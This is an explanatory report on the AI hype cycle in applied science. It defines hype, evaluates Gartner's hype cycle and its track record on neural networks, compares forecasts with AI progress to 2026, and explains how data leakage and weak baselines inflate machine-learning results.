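# The AI hype cycle: how overpromising in machine learning leads to disappointment in applied science

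## What counts as hype, a narrow success and a grand plan

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as translating a text or finding a tumour on a scan. Since the field got its name in the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have several times promised more than the systems of the day could do. Disappointment followed, and sometimes funders cut their support sharply, which is known as an AI winter. The "AI hype cycle" is this pattern of inflated expectations, disappointment and later recovery. It affects applied sciences such as medicine and chemistry, where researchers use AI as a tool. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program because of an inflated claim may get one that misses illness. A funder who remembers the disappointment may then refuse to pay for the next method, even if it works.

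### The basic terms

Most current AI systems come out of machine learning. In ordinary programming a person writes the rules the computer follows, whereas in machine learning a person supplies examples and an algorithm works out a rule that fits them. To build a program that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays, a team might collect thousands of X-rays that doctors have already labelled with a diagnosis. The algorithm guesses the diagnosis for each X-ray, compares its guess with the doctor's and adjusts itself to reduce the error slightly, repeating this many times. This process is called training, the X-rays are the training data, and the finished program is a model.

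A neural network is the type of model behind nearly all the systems in the news. It consists of many simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and training changes those numbers. Neural networks also underlie today's general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

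A high score on the training data proves little, since a model can memorise the answers. Developers therefore hold back some examples, the test data, and score the model on those. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, no example should belong to both sets. If X-rays of the same patient end up in both, the model can score well by recognising the patient, and the score will overstate how well it would do in a new hospital. Researchers call this data leakage, meaning that the model had information in training that it would not have in real use.

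A benchmark is a standard test that teams run on their models to compare results. A baseline is the existing method against which a team compares a new one, and Google describes it as a way to find the least that a new model must achieve to be useful. Leaving out the baseline can make a poor model look good. For example, a model that predicts which of 1,000 patients will suffer a rare complication might be right about 95% of them. If only 50 patients suffer it, a doctor who answered "no" every time would also be right about 95%, so the model would be no more accurate than that baseline.

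### Hype, fraud, error and forecast

In this report, hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Scholars draw the boundary differently. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, calls any claim about performance or capability AI hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. One of her examples is a researcher who reports that a model "understands language" when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, treats hype as a fault of communication that can occur even when the science is sound. Someone exaggerates the benefits of a piece of science, or the evidence for those benefits, and so invites conclusions that the evidence does not yet support.

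Intemann illustrates this with a 2016 trial of stem cells in stroke patients. The trial was designed to check safety and had eighteen patients and no comparison group, so it could not show whether the treatment worked. But the *Washington Post* ran a headline about "stunned" researchers and an experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, and the lead scientist warned against overselling, so it is hard to find anyone who lied. Still, a reader would probably have come away believing that the treatment worked and was safe, although six of the eighteen patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Hype can also come from omission, as when newspapers describe the injections that famous athletes receive without mentioning that trials have found no benefit for many of the injuries treated.

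Fraud differs from hype because it involves deceit about the facts. Theranos, an American company, said it could run many blood tests on a single drop, and Intemann classes the case as fraud because the company fabricated its claims about what the technology could do. Thais recounts an AI case in which the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for recognising objects in pictures, to get better numbers for its marketing. Rules against misconduct already cover such behaviour, but they do little about a press release that creates a false impression using only true statements.

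A false claim can be an honest error, made without deceit or exaggeration. BERT, an early language model, did well on a benchmark meant to measure whether a system could follow an argument. Two researchers, Niven and Kao, later found that the model was exploiting accidental statistical patterns in the wording of the questions. The score was real, and the people who had reported it had no reason to doubt what it meant. Someone who went on citing it as proof of reasoning after Niven and Kao had published would be hyping the model, even though the same claim was an honest error before the evidence changed.

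Forecasts are the hardest claims to classify. Intemann points out that all science goes beyond the current evidence, since generalisations always cover cases nobody has yet observed, and that investors and policymakers need predictions to make decisions. So boldness alone does not make a prediction hype. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) describes this exchange in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

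Claims about the present deserve less patience than forecasts. In 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla called self-driving almost a solved problem, and in 2017 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of self-driving cars that "we can realize this vision right now". Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, but the statements were still hype because they described an ability that no car had at the time. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a forecast was hype, since careful forecasts can fail and reckless ones can come true by luck. That depends on whether the speaker presented a guess as a guess, and how good the reasons for it were at the time.

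How good the reasons must be depends partly on the audience. Intemann argues that a scientist may emphasize a project's promise in a grant application because expert readers can judge it for themselves. The same words from a head of government to the public need far stronger support, since few listeners can check them and some will act on them. Hype is therefore partly a matter of judgement, so fair-minded people may disagree about borderline cases, and counting enthusiastic adjectives is not enough to measure it.

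### A protein's shape and a cure for disease

Promises about AI in science differ greatly in how easily they can be checked. The easiest to check concern narrow tasks, which are scientific problems with a defined input, a defined output and an agreed way to score the answer. One example is predicting the shape of a protein, a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional form. The input is the order of the amino acids, and the output is the position of the protein's parts after folding. Scientists score a prediction by calculating how far those positions are from the ones measured in a laboratory.

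A grand plan, at the other end, is a promise that AI will transform a whole field or institution, with no agreed test of success. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. The forecast has a date, but it leaves open which diseases count towards "most", whether a treatment that controls a disease counts as a cure, and how much AI must contribute to count as having helped. The headline omits the word "help". Mion also reported that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Biologists can test that finding in a laboratory, but they will learn little about most diseases from the result.

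A narrow task is one that people have specified well, whatever its difficulty or importance. Proving a famous theorem is a narrow task because mathematicians agree on what a proof is, even if they may fail to find one for a century. "Narrow AI" is a different idea, Bengio and colleagues' term for a system that can do only one task or a few similar ones. A general-purpose chatbot can succeed at a narrow task, and much of the recent progress in mathematics happened that way. A grand plan can be correct, but its weakness is that supporters and critics can argue for years without a result that would oblige either side to concede.

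### The cycle in five steps

In outline, the hype cycle in applied science runs as follows.

1. A research team, its university, its company or a journalist overstates a result.
2. Others widen the claim from one task to a whole field.
3. Money and people follow the wider claim.
4. Doctors, chemists or engineers try the technology in their own work, which puts the promise to the test.
5. Funders and users withdraw their support, or move it to the uses that work.

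*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines terms that have a narrow technical meaning for specialists and a much richer one for everybody else. For example, a team led by Jason Wei showed that language models solve some problems better when they first write out intermediate steps. The team left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but used the phrase "Elicits Reasoning" in the paper's title. Specialists can read the word as shorthand for writing out steps, while an investor or a minister is more likely to think of a mind at work. The criticism has aged a little, since models that solve open mathematical problems deserve the word more than the models of a few years ago did, but it still explains how a claim can grow without anyone saying something false.

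Investors then reward the wider version. According to Thais, private investment in AI was eighteen times as large in 2022 as in 2013, and investors who expect quick returns give researchers a reason to exaggerate how fast and how new their work is. Funding often arrives well before the work is tested in use. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London company that designs medicines with AI, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $5 billion. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, spoke of a conviction that AI could model biology "at the most fundamental molecular level". The company reported good preclinical results (from before any test in people), but its first medicines had not yet reached clinical trials. The investment is not in itself evidence of hype, since investors routinely fund unproven medicines.

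The sequence can break at any step. Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, came with claims of scientific reasoning, but critics debunked them so quickly that they never became a promise with money behind it. Some promises are met. Professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. A failed promise also does not always lose its maker support. Musk repeatedly had to qualify the claims about self-driving, but investors kept funding the technology. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about technology in general, that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. The consultancy Gartner, which popularised the term "hype cycle", draws it as a smooth curve with five phases, which differ from the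 five steps above.

### Believing too much and dismissing too much

Believing too much of a claim about AI can do harm, as it has with claims in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several heads of government praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine based on two non-randomised studies, each with fewer than forty patients. As a result, according to Intemann, patients with lupus, who needed the drug, ran short of it, some people took overdoses, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments because they assumed the best one already existed.

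Dismissing too much also does harm. In 1995 a press release from the American Heart Association led news agencies to report that a common type of blood-pressure drug might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60%. They left out that the danger mainly concerned patients who already had heart disease and took high doses of short-acting versions. Some patients who had little to fear stopped taking their medicine. Intemann calls this kind of exaggeration alarmism and considers it closely related to hype.

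Recent forecasts about AI have more often been too low than too high. In October 2026, Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. AI seems to have done it in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Company leaders, whom many people accuse of hype, were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

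Todd's record does not justify every large claim, though. The biggest surprises came in benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, where results are easy to check. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

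## Gartner's hype cycle and its record on neural networks

Gartner, an American firm that sells technology research and advice to companies, has drawn the same curve of rising, collapsing and recovering expectations since 1995. Its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI* says the firm publishes more than 130 such charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations. The full report sold for $7,500 at the time of WHYY's public-radio story *Believe the hype*. In that story, Hung LeHong of Gartner said that most buyers were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. The engineers who develop the technologies may see only the free one-page summary.

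### How the curve works

The analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the curve in a 1995 Gartner report, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". According to the technology writer David Gerard, she adapted both the curve and the phrase "hype phase" from a graph by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick did not assume that technologies would follow the path, and he thought that only those with a future would achieve the growth that all vendors promise. Linden and Fenn (2003) went further in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, telling clients to expect that most technologies will "inevitably" pass through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They reasoned that technologies differ but the people reacting to them stay the same.

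Linden and Fenn put "visibility" on the vertical axis and "maturity" on the horizontal one. Media speculation drives the curve's first rise, when hardly anyone has used the technology, and better performance and wider use drive the second. The peak usually comes while the products are still poor or do not exist. They also described the market events that mark each phase.

| Phase | Market signs | Share of the target audience using it |
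|---|---|---|
| Technology Trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Only laboratory prototypes exist. | None |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | The mass media join in, and start-ups sell expensive first products that need a lot of adapting. Bad press begins as the faults emerge. | Almost none |
| Trough of Disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, media interest fades, and suppliers merge or close. The surviving suppliers improve their products. | Under 5% |
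| Slope of Enlightenment | Companies learn where the technology works and where it doesn't. Suppliers bring out second and third generations. | From under 5% towards 30% |
| Plateau of Productivity | Products work out of the box, and cautious companies start to buy them. | About 30%, and growing fast |

Prices follow the same course. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, when the technology was on its first rise, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5. Gartner ends the curve where the plateau begins, at about 30% adoption, because adoption grows fastest from there and the interesting uncertainty is over.

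Linden and Fenn distinguished three speeds at which technologies cross the curve. "Normal" technologies take five to eight years. "Long-fuse" ones, such as email and the internet, take one or two decades because they depend on new science, infrastructure or rules, or on scarce skills. "Fast-track" ones, such as text messaging, take two to four years and skip the peak and the trough. In *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese abstract of that year's AI chart, Gartner gave three to five years as common and added that some innovations "fall off along the way".

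Gartner's analysts agree on a technology's position on the hype cycle through discussion rather than calculation. They consider both its hype and its maturity, giving more weight to hype in the early phases. The same technology can hold different positions on different charts. Linden and Fenn gave the example of speech recognition, which might be on the slope of enlightenment in call centres and still in the trough of disillusionment on desktop computers.

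### From phoenix to trough

In 2003, Linden and Fenn called AI a "phoenix", a technology that repeatedly passes through enthusiasm and disillusionment. They put biometrics and intelligent agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, in the same category. They wrote that phoenixes usually move very slowly because of basic problems of method. They also cited AI as a case of science-fiction fascination running far ahead of real capabilities. By then, expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules, had shrunk to niche uses. The phoenix label fits the field's history, but Linden and Fenn gave no way to predict the next rise or to recognise one that would last.

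Gartner's best-known chart is the yearly Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, for which the firm picks a few dozen entries from about 2,000 candidates. Machine learning was on it by 2015, when Gartner (2015) listed it among the technologies that a digital business should consider. This was late, because a deep neural network had won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012, and specialists had been moving to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, ever since. The next year, Gartner (2016) listed machine learning again and credited "unprecedented advances in deep neural networks" with helping to make smart machines the most disruptive technology of the coming decade, but the chart still had no entry for deep learning.

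Woodie (2017) reported in *How AI Fares in Gartner's Latest Hype Cycle* that deep learning joined the chart that year, already at the peak. The chart therefore never showed it rising. Machine learning was also at the peak, in much the same place as the year before, and Gartner expected both to reach the plateau in two to five years. Woodie noted that companies in many industries were already using machine learning, which is odd if Linden and Fenn were right that the peak comes before almost anyone has adopted a technology.

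The forecast was due to come true between 2019 and 2022. But Gartner (2019) replaced most of the 2018 entries with technologies it had not featured before, while noting that the retired ones were still important. Neither machine learning nor deep learning is among the 29 technologies on the 2019 chart, although some specialised descendants are, so a client who relied on this chart could not check whether they reached the plateau on time. Judged by use, Gartner was probably about right. *Generative AI and Foundation Models Face Inflated Expectations* (Crouse, 2023) reports that by 2023 the firm counted computer vision, which now depends mostly on deep learning, among the most mature applications of AI.

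Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, pictures or computer code, moved much faster. Gartner put it at the peak in an article on its 2023 chart for AI, but also credited systems like ChatGPT with real productivity gains for programmers and office workers. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) said generative AI was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations", although the chart still showed it in the peak region, on the edge of the trough, as the trade news site BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out. The speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a talk for clients, attributed AI's speed through the cycle partly to investment over the previous year and a half to two years.

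In July 2024, Gartner (2024) put generative AI at the peak of a narrower chart on procurement (how companies buy goods and services) and predicted that it would reach the plateau within two years. At the start of that year, 73% of procurement leaders had expected to adopt it by December. Twelve months after the forecast, Gartner (2025) placed it in the trough. Some early adopters were saving money and working more efficiently, but many organisations had uneven returns and were hindered by scattered, low-quality purchasing data. To meet the forecast, the technology would have had to climb the whole slope in the remaining year. Linden and Fenn allowed at least two years for the full curve even for their fastest technologies, which skip the trough.

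Generative AI as a whole was in the trough by August 2025. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), Gartner found that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on it in the previous year, and that fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied. Only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI. At the same time, Gartner (2025) placed multimodal AI, meaning models that handle text, pictures and sound together, near the top of the peak. The leading chatbots were already multimodal, so the same product could belong both in the trough and near the peak.

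In 2026 the excitement moved to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. They are closely related to the intelligent agents that Linden and Fenn had classed as phoenixes. Gartner issued its first chart for AI agents in April and put them at the peak, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The latest edition of the general AI chart followed on October 1. Gartner (2026) reported that only 17% of organisations had deployed agents and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Both expectations can come true, since a company can cancel one agent project and keep another.

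The 17% doesn't fit the model well, though. By the 2003 marks, a technology at the peak has almost no users, and one starting up the slope often has adoption far below 5%. The comparison is rough, because an organisation with a single working agent may count towards the 17%, while Linden and Fenn meant a share of the potential market. Even so, it seems that either the adoption marks no longer apply or agents are further along than their position suggests.

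### What happened when people tested it

Large companies let the charts influence their investments, so a few researchers have tried to check them. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for energy and utilities between 2003 and 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared Gartner's account with the number of news articles, as a measure of visibility, and of search requests, as a measure of users' interest. After this comparison, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach" and urged Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model.

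Three technologies are a small sample, and seven years is a short time in energy, where new plants take years to plan and build. A defender of Gartner could say that tidal power needs more time to develop. The criticism of Gartner's method is harder to answer, because without a formula, two analysts with the same evidence can place a technology at different points on the curve, and nobody can show which of them is right.

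Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. The pattern should be easiest to find there, because Gartner's analysts chose the entries and placed them with the curve in mind, but they found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. Dedehayir and Steinert still thought hype was worth studying, and proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within other models of how technologies develop, without necessarily keeping Gartner's. Steinert also worked on the earlier study, so this one is not a wholly independent confirmation of it.

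In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures who had spent twenty years bringing technology products to market, looked for a retrospective on Gartner's hype cycle charts, found none, and wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, which Machine Learning Times republished, opens with the first chart, from 1995. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, has become commonplace, while emergent computing has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost finished in 1995 but took decades longer to mature.

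Icon Ventures judged that Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on the networking blog ipSpace, lists the firm's main conclusions. Nobody noticed major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. Many technologies died, while others made progress when nobody was looking. Sometimes the idea was right but the execution failed, and some problems took far longer than anyone had expected. Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* also cites an analysis of the charts since 2000, which found that few technologies go through an identifiable cycle.

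Mullany decided in hindsight which technologies were major, and one investor's reading of twenty charts is not a controlled study. His evidence is also more relevant to Gartner's choice of entries than to the curve, because a technology that Gartner overlooked may still have had a peak and a trough. Gartner's analysts missed the rise of deep learning, for example, but expectations about it still rose steeply.

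### A curve without a scale

None of this has refuted the model, partly because its vertical axis is hard to measure. Steinert and Leifer counted news articles and called the total visibility, but Gartner's 2025 abstract labels the axis "expectations", which are harder to count, and gives no unit. Linden and Fenn also allowed each technology its own scale. Mesh networking, which matters mainly to wireless companies, may get less attention at its peak than video on demand. So the peak is only the highest point a given technology reaches, and nobody can be sure it has been reached until expectations have fallen.

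Gartner's model also allows many exceptions. A technology that skips the peak is on the "fast track", one that peaks repeatedly is a "phoenix", and one that works but never finds enough customers is a "ghost". If a competitor replaces it, it is "extinct", and if it disappears into other products, it is "embedded". A technology can also move backwards. Cloud AI services, which customers rent over the internet, were on the slope in 2023 and back in the trough in 2024. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that Gartner blamed the arrival of many new generative services with unreliable capacity and fluctuating costs, and thought these might be growing pains. Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they let the model fit one peak, several peaks or none, over anything from two years to several decades, so it is hard to imagine a history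 that would contradict it.

A stricter version of the hype cycle could be tested and proved wrong. A researcher would choose a set of technologies and a measure, such as news articles per month, in advance, and define a trough as, for example, a fall of at least half from the peak. After ten years, the researcher would count how many technologies had risen, fallen and recovered. Because Gartner says "most", the claim would fail if the share were 50% or less.

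Recovery also looks more certain than it is because people judge by the survivors. Suppose that 100 technologies reach a peak of expectations and collapse, and that 30 of them recover. Twenty years later, someone who looks at the technologies in everyday use finds those 30, overlooks the 70 that nobody uses, and concludes that success follows disappointment. An investor at the bottom of the trough faced a 30% chance of recovery, but Gartner's curve shows every technology in the trough recovering.

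Gartner's yearly charts make failed technologies hard to count. Woodie observed that an entry may disappear because the technology is no longer "emerging" or because interest in it has died away, which are nearly opposite outcomes. A few failures stay on the chart. By 2017, smart dust, a system of tiny sensors, had been there for years without moving beyond the first phase, and Gartner still put it more than ten years from the plateau. Technologies judged to have failed can also succeed later. Linden and Fenn counted video on demand among the failures in 2003, and hundreds of millions of people now watch television that way.

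### The case for using it anyway

Gartner's best defence is that the chart is an aid to timing. The chart should help companies avoid four mistakes that Gartner lists: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. Gartner's main page for the product says clients use the charts to learn about a technology's promise in the context of their own industry. On this view, the curve only has to be common enough to make managers pause before buying at the height of the excitement, even if some technologies don't follow it.

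Linden and Fenn made the advice more specific by dividing companies into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters. Even aggressive companies should adopt a technology before the trough only if it is strategically important. Moderate and conservative companies can usually wait for others to learn the hard lessons, unless a technology serves a key business objective. All three groups should look again when the press has lost interest, because by then better products exist and other companies know how to use them. This advice is sensible, and following it in 2003 would have helped a manager ignore many unfounded claims.

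The second half of this advice, "Don't give up in the trough", is good only for technologies that will recover, and the chart can't identify them because technologies that will fail are in the same position. Linden and Fenn seem to have recognized this, since they recommended other tools, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies against each other inside a company. Gartner is less modest in its marketing. Its 2025 abstract offers clients an "objective map", while the legal notice below it describes the content as opinions that readers should not take as statements of fact.

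### Disappointed buyers and improving models

In August 2025, the month generative AI appeared in the trough, Todd submitted formal forecasts of AI progress to an expert panel. He later scored those forecasts and other people's, which gives an independent record of the period. By his count, the public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

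By the end of 2025, four months into the trough, models had scored 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. They had also scored 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, where he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours by December, which seems to be on track.

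Todd attributes some of his errors to arithmetic. Progress on many benchmarks is steady on a logarithmic scale, which means that scores multiply by a similar factor in each period. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%. A forecaster who adds two points instead will predict 12%, which is far too low. Todd also underestimated progress because it had sped up in 2024 and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, as it did.

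Sales rose as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario built around an unusually rapid takeoff, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning at a rate of about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress was slower than in the scenario, at 70% to 90% of its pace. Todd may also have been too optimistic about the leading companies' total revenue, which his median forecast put at $225 billion by the end of 2026. He chose which of his own predictions to score, though he reported the misses plainly.

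Business customers were less happy. In a 2026 Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an AI-first approach, and about 11% did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. The Huxiu article cites IBM's finding that 25% of AI projects delivered the return executives expected and 16% had spread across the whole company. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, only 5% of companies were getting value from AI at scale. Huxiu also reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.8 billion, over 40% more than in the previous quarter.

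These records are easier to reconcile if business sentiment and technical progress are separate curves, as in Linden and Fenn's 2003 diagram. There, a technology's performance follows its own S-curve, while the hype cycle also reflects people's attitudes. A company's satisfaction depends on its hopes and the quality of its data as well as on what the model can do. If executives' hopes grow faster than the models improve, they can be more disappointed each year by a product that keeps getting better. A trough in the hype cycle therefore doesn't mean that the technology has stalled.

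The curves affect each other. Better performance is supposed to drive the climb out of the trough, and unreliable performance helped cause the fall. In October 2026 Gartner said that concerns had shifted from what the models can do to how reliable the applications are and whether they pay. Reliability depends partly on the model, since someone has to check the output of a system that gives plausible but wrong answers. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear questions and known answers, while a purchasing department has to cope with incomplete records and vague requests. A model can therefore improve enormously on benchmarks but only somewhat at purchasing work.

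Revenue doesn't fit neatly on either curve. Companies pay for trials before they know whether the trials will succeed, so some of the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July comes from companies betting on future value. But the 2003 trough was marked by fading media interest and suppliers merging or closing, and apart from disappointed executives, almost nothing about generative AI since August 2025 resembles that. Todd also reports more modest progress in use than on benchmarks. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which is higher than expected but leaves more than nine tasks in ten without AI.

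Gartner's forecast of cancelled agent projects will provide a further check at the end of 2027. If the cancellations come, the reasons will matter more than the number. Cancellations would be evidence about the technology if the agents could not do the work, but not if companies dropped them because poor accounting left the costs unclear.

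## How a study comes to claim more than it shows

Gartner's curve begins with a breakthrough that attracts publicity. In applied science, the breakthrough is usually a published result, such as a model that diagnoses a disease more accurately or runs a simulation faster than earlier methods. The reported performance can be inflated before any journalist or investor reads about it, even when the researchers are honest. They may have let some of the test answers into the training data, compared the model with a weak alternative, or run many experiments and published only the best result.

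### Test answers in the training data

Data leakage is easiest to see when the same examples appear in both the training data and the test data. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis for 70% of the X-rays it has never seen. Its developers test it on 100 X-rays, but 40 of them are copies from the training data, and the model has memorised their diagnoses. It gets all 40 copies right and 42 (70%) of the other 60, so it scores 82%. It will still be right about only 70% of new patients.

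With 10 copies instead of 40, the same model would score 73%. Ten copies is closer to the overlap that *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports for popular image benchmarks, where up to 10% of the test images also appeared in the collections that developers use to train image models.

Duplicates are one form of leakage, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* as any false link between a model's inputs and the right answer that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They distinguish eight types.

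| What goes wrong | Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set | Scoring a model on the examples that trained it |
| | Joint preparation | Copying rare cases to balance the data, then splitting it, so that copies land in both sets |
| | Joint choice of inputs | Using all the patients, including the test patients, to pick the genes that best track a disease |
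| | Duplicates | The same X-ray in both sets |
| The model has information it should not have | Illegitimate inputs | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| The test data do not match the claim | Data from the future | Training on later years and testing on earlier ones |
| | Related examples | Tissue samples from one patient in both sets, when the claim concerns new patients |
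| | Biased sample | Leaving the borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

Some of these are textbook errors, but others take knowledge of the subject to spot. A programmer might not notice that a list of medicines reveals the diagnosis, so Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify each input they use.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* first collected 22 papers in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they covered 294 affected studies in 17 fields. The latest update, from May 2024, counts 648 affected papers in 30 fields. Error rates vary a lot. Individual reviews found errors in 156 of 171 papers in legal research and 39 of 50 in radiology, but 18 of 122 in neuroimaging.

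The list is not a random sample, and reviewers may well look first where they suspect trouble, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the count a lower bound, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Medicine dominates the list, but in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* they suggest that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work.

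They also re-ran a group of studies on predicting civil wars. Four papers by political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Some of the models scored well over 90% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. All four papers had leakage. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth had included inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

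Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. According to *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), none of them even beat the simple rule that a country at war last year will be at war this year. Reviewers could not have found the errors by reading the papers, because the errors were in the data and the code.

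Scores inflated by leakage also make it harder for careful researchers to publish. In the X-ray example, a rival team whose better model was right about 75% of new patients would appear to have done worse than the team that scored 82%. Frustrated researchers have told Kapoor and Narayanan that they cannot publish sound work because it does not beat the inflated "state of the art". The two also say that researchers who expect AI to work well assume they made a mistake when a model does badly, and adjust it. When it does well, they tend to believe the score, although that is when they should look for leakage.

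Some kinds of leakage distort results much more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) ran 29 experiments on 2,047 datasets, each comparing a correct procedure with one that had a single deliberate fault. Roth measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Rescaling all the data before splitting it, the fault that textbooks stress most, changed AUC by at most 0.005. Duplicates had the largest effect, more than 0.07 in extreme cases. The effect was greatest for models that memorise individual examples easily. The jump from 70% to 82% assumes perfect memory, so it is the most that 40 duplicates could cause.

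Roth's results are averages over tables of data, and images or text may behave differently. An average can also be a poor guide to a single study. Filling in missing values from the whole dataset belongs to the group of faults that Roth found nearly harmless, yet it was one of the errors that invalidated the civil-war results.

### A good score for the wrong question

A clean test can still mislead if it measures something other than what the study claims. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a *Nature Communications* paper in which Kim and colleagues trained a model on 22 million enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The task looks narrow. The model takes the order of an enzyme's amino acids and predicts a number from a standard catalogue of functions, and its predictions can be scored against known answers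 in UniProt, a public database.

The model did well on enzymes that the team had held back for testing. Kim and colleagues then applied it to enzymes of unknown function and reported about 450 new predictions. They picked three at random, tested them in the laboratory and reported that all three were correct.

One of the three was YciO, a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied it more than a decade earlier and knew that it did not have the function the model predicted, which a related protein, TsaC, performs. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC, even if it makes extra YciO. The activity Kim and colleagues measured in YciO was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. Their laboratory test had detected a real but faint side effect rather than the protein's function.

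De Crécy-Lagard and her colleagues then checked the rest and found that 135 of the "new" predictions were already in UniProt. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions, some of them up to 12 times, which is implausible in a single bacterium. Those two groups make up 63% of the predictions. Others contradicted basic biology, such as the prediction that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

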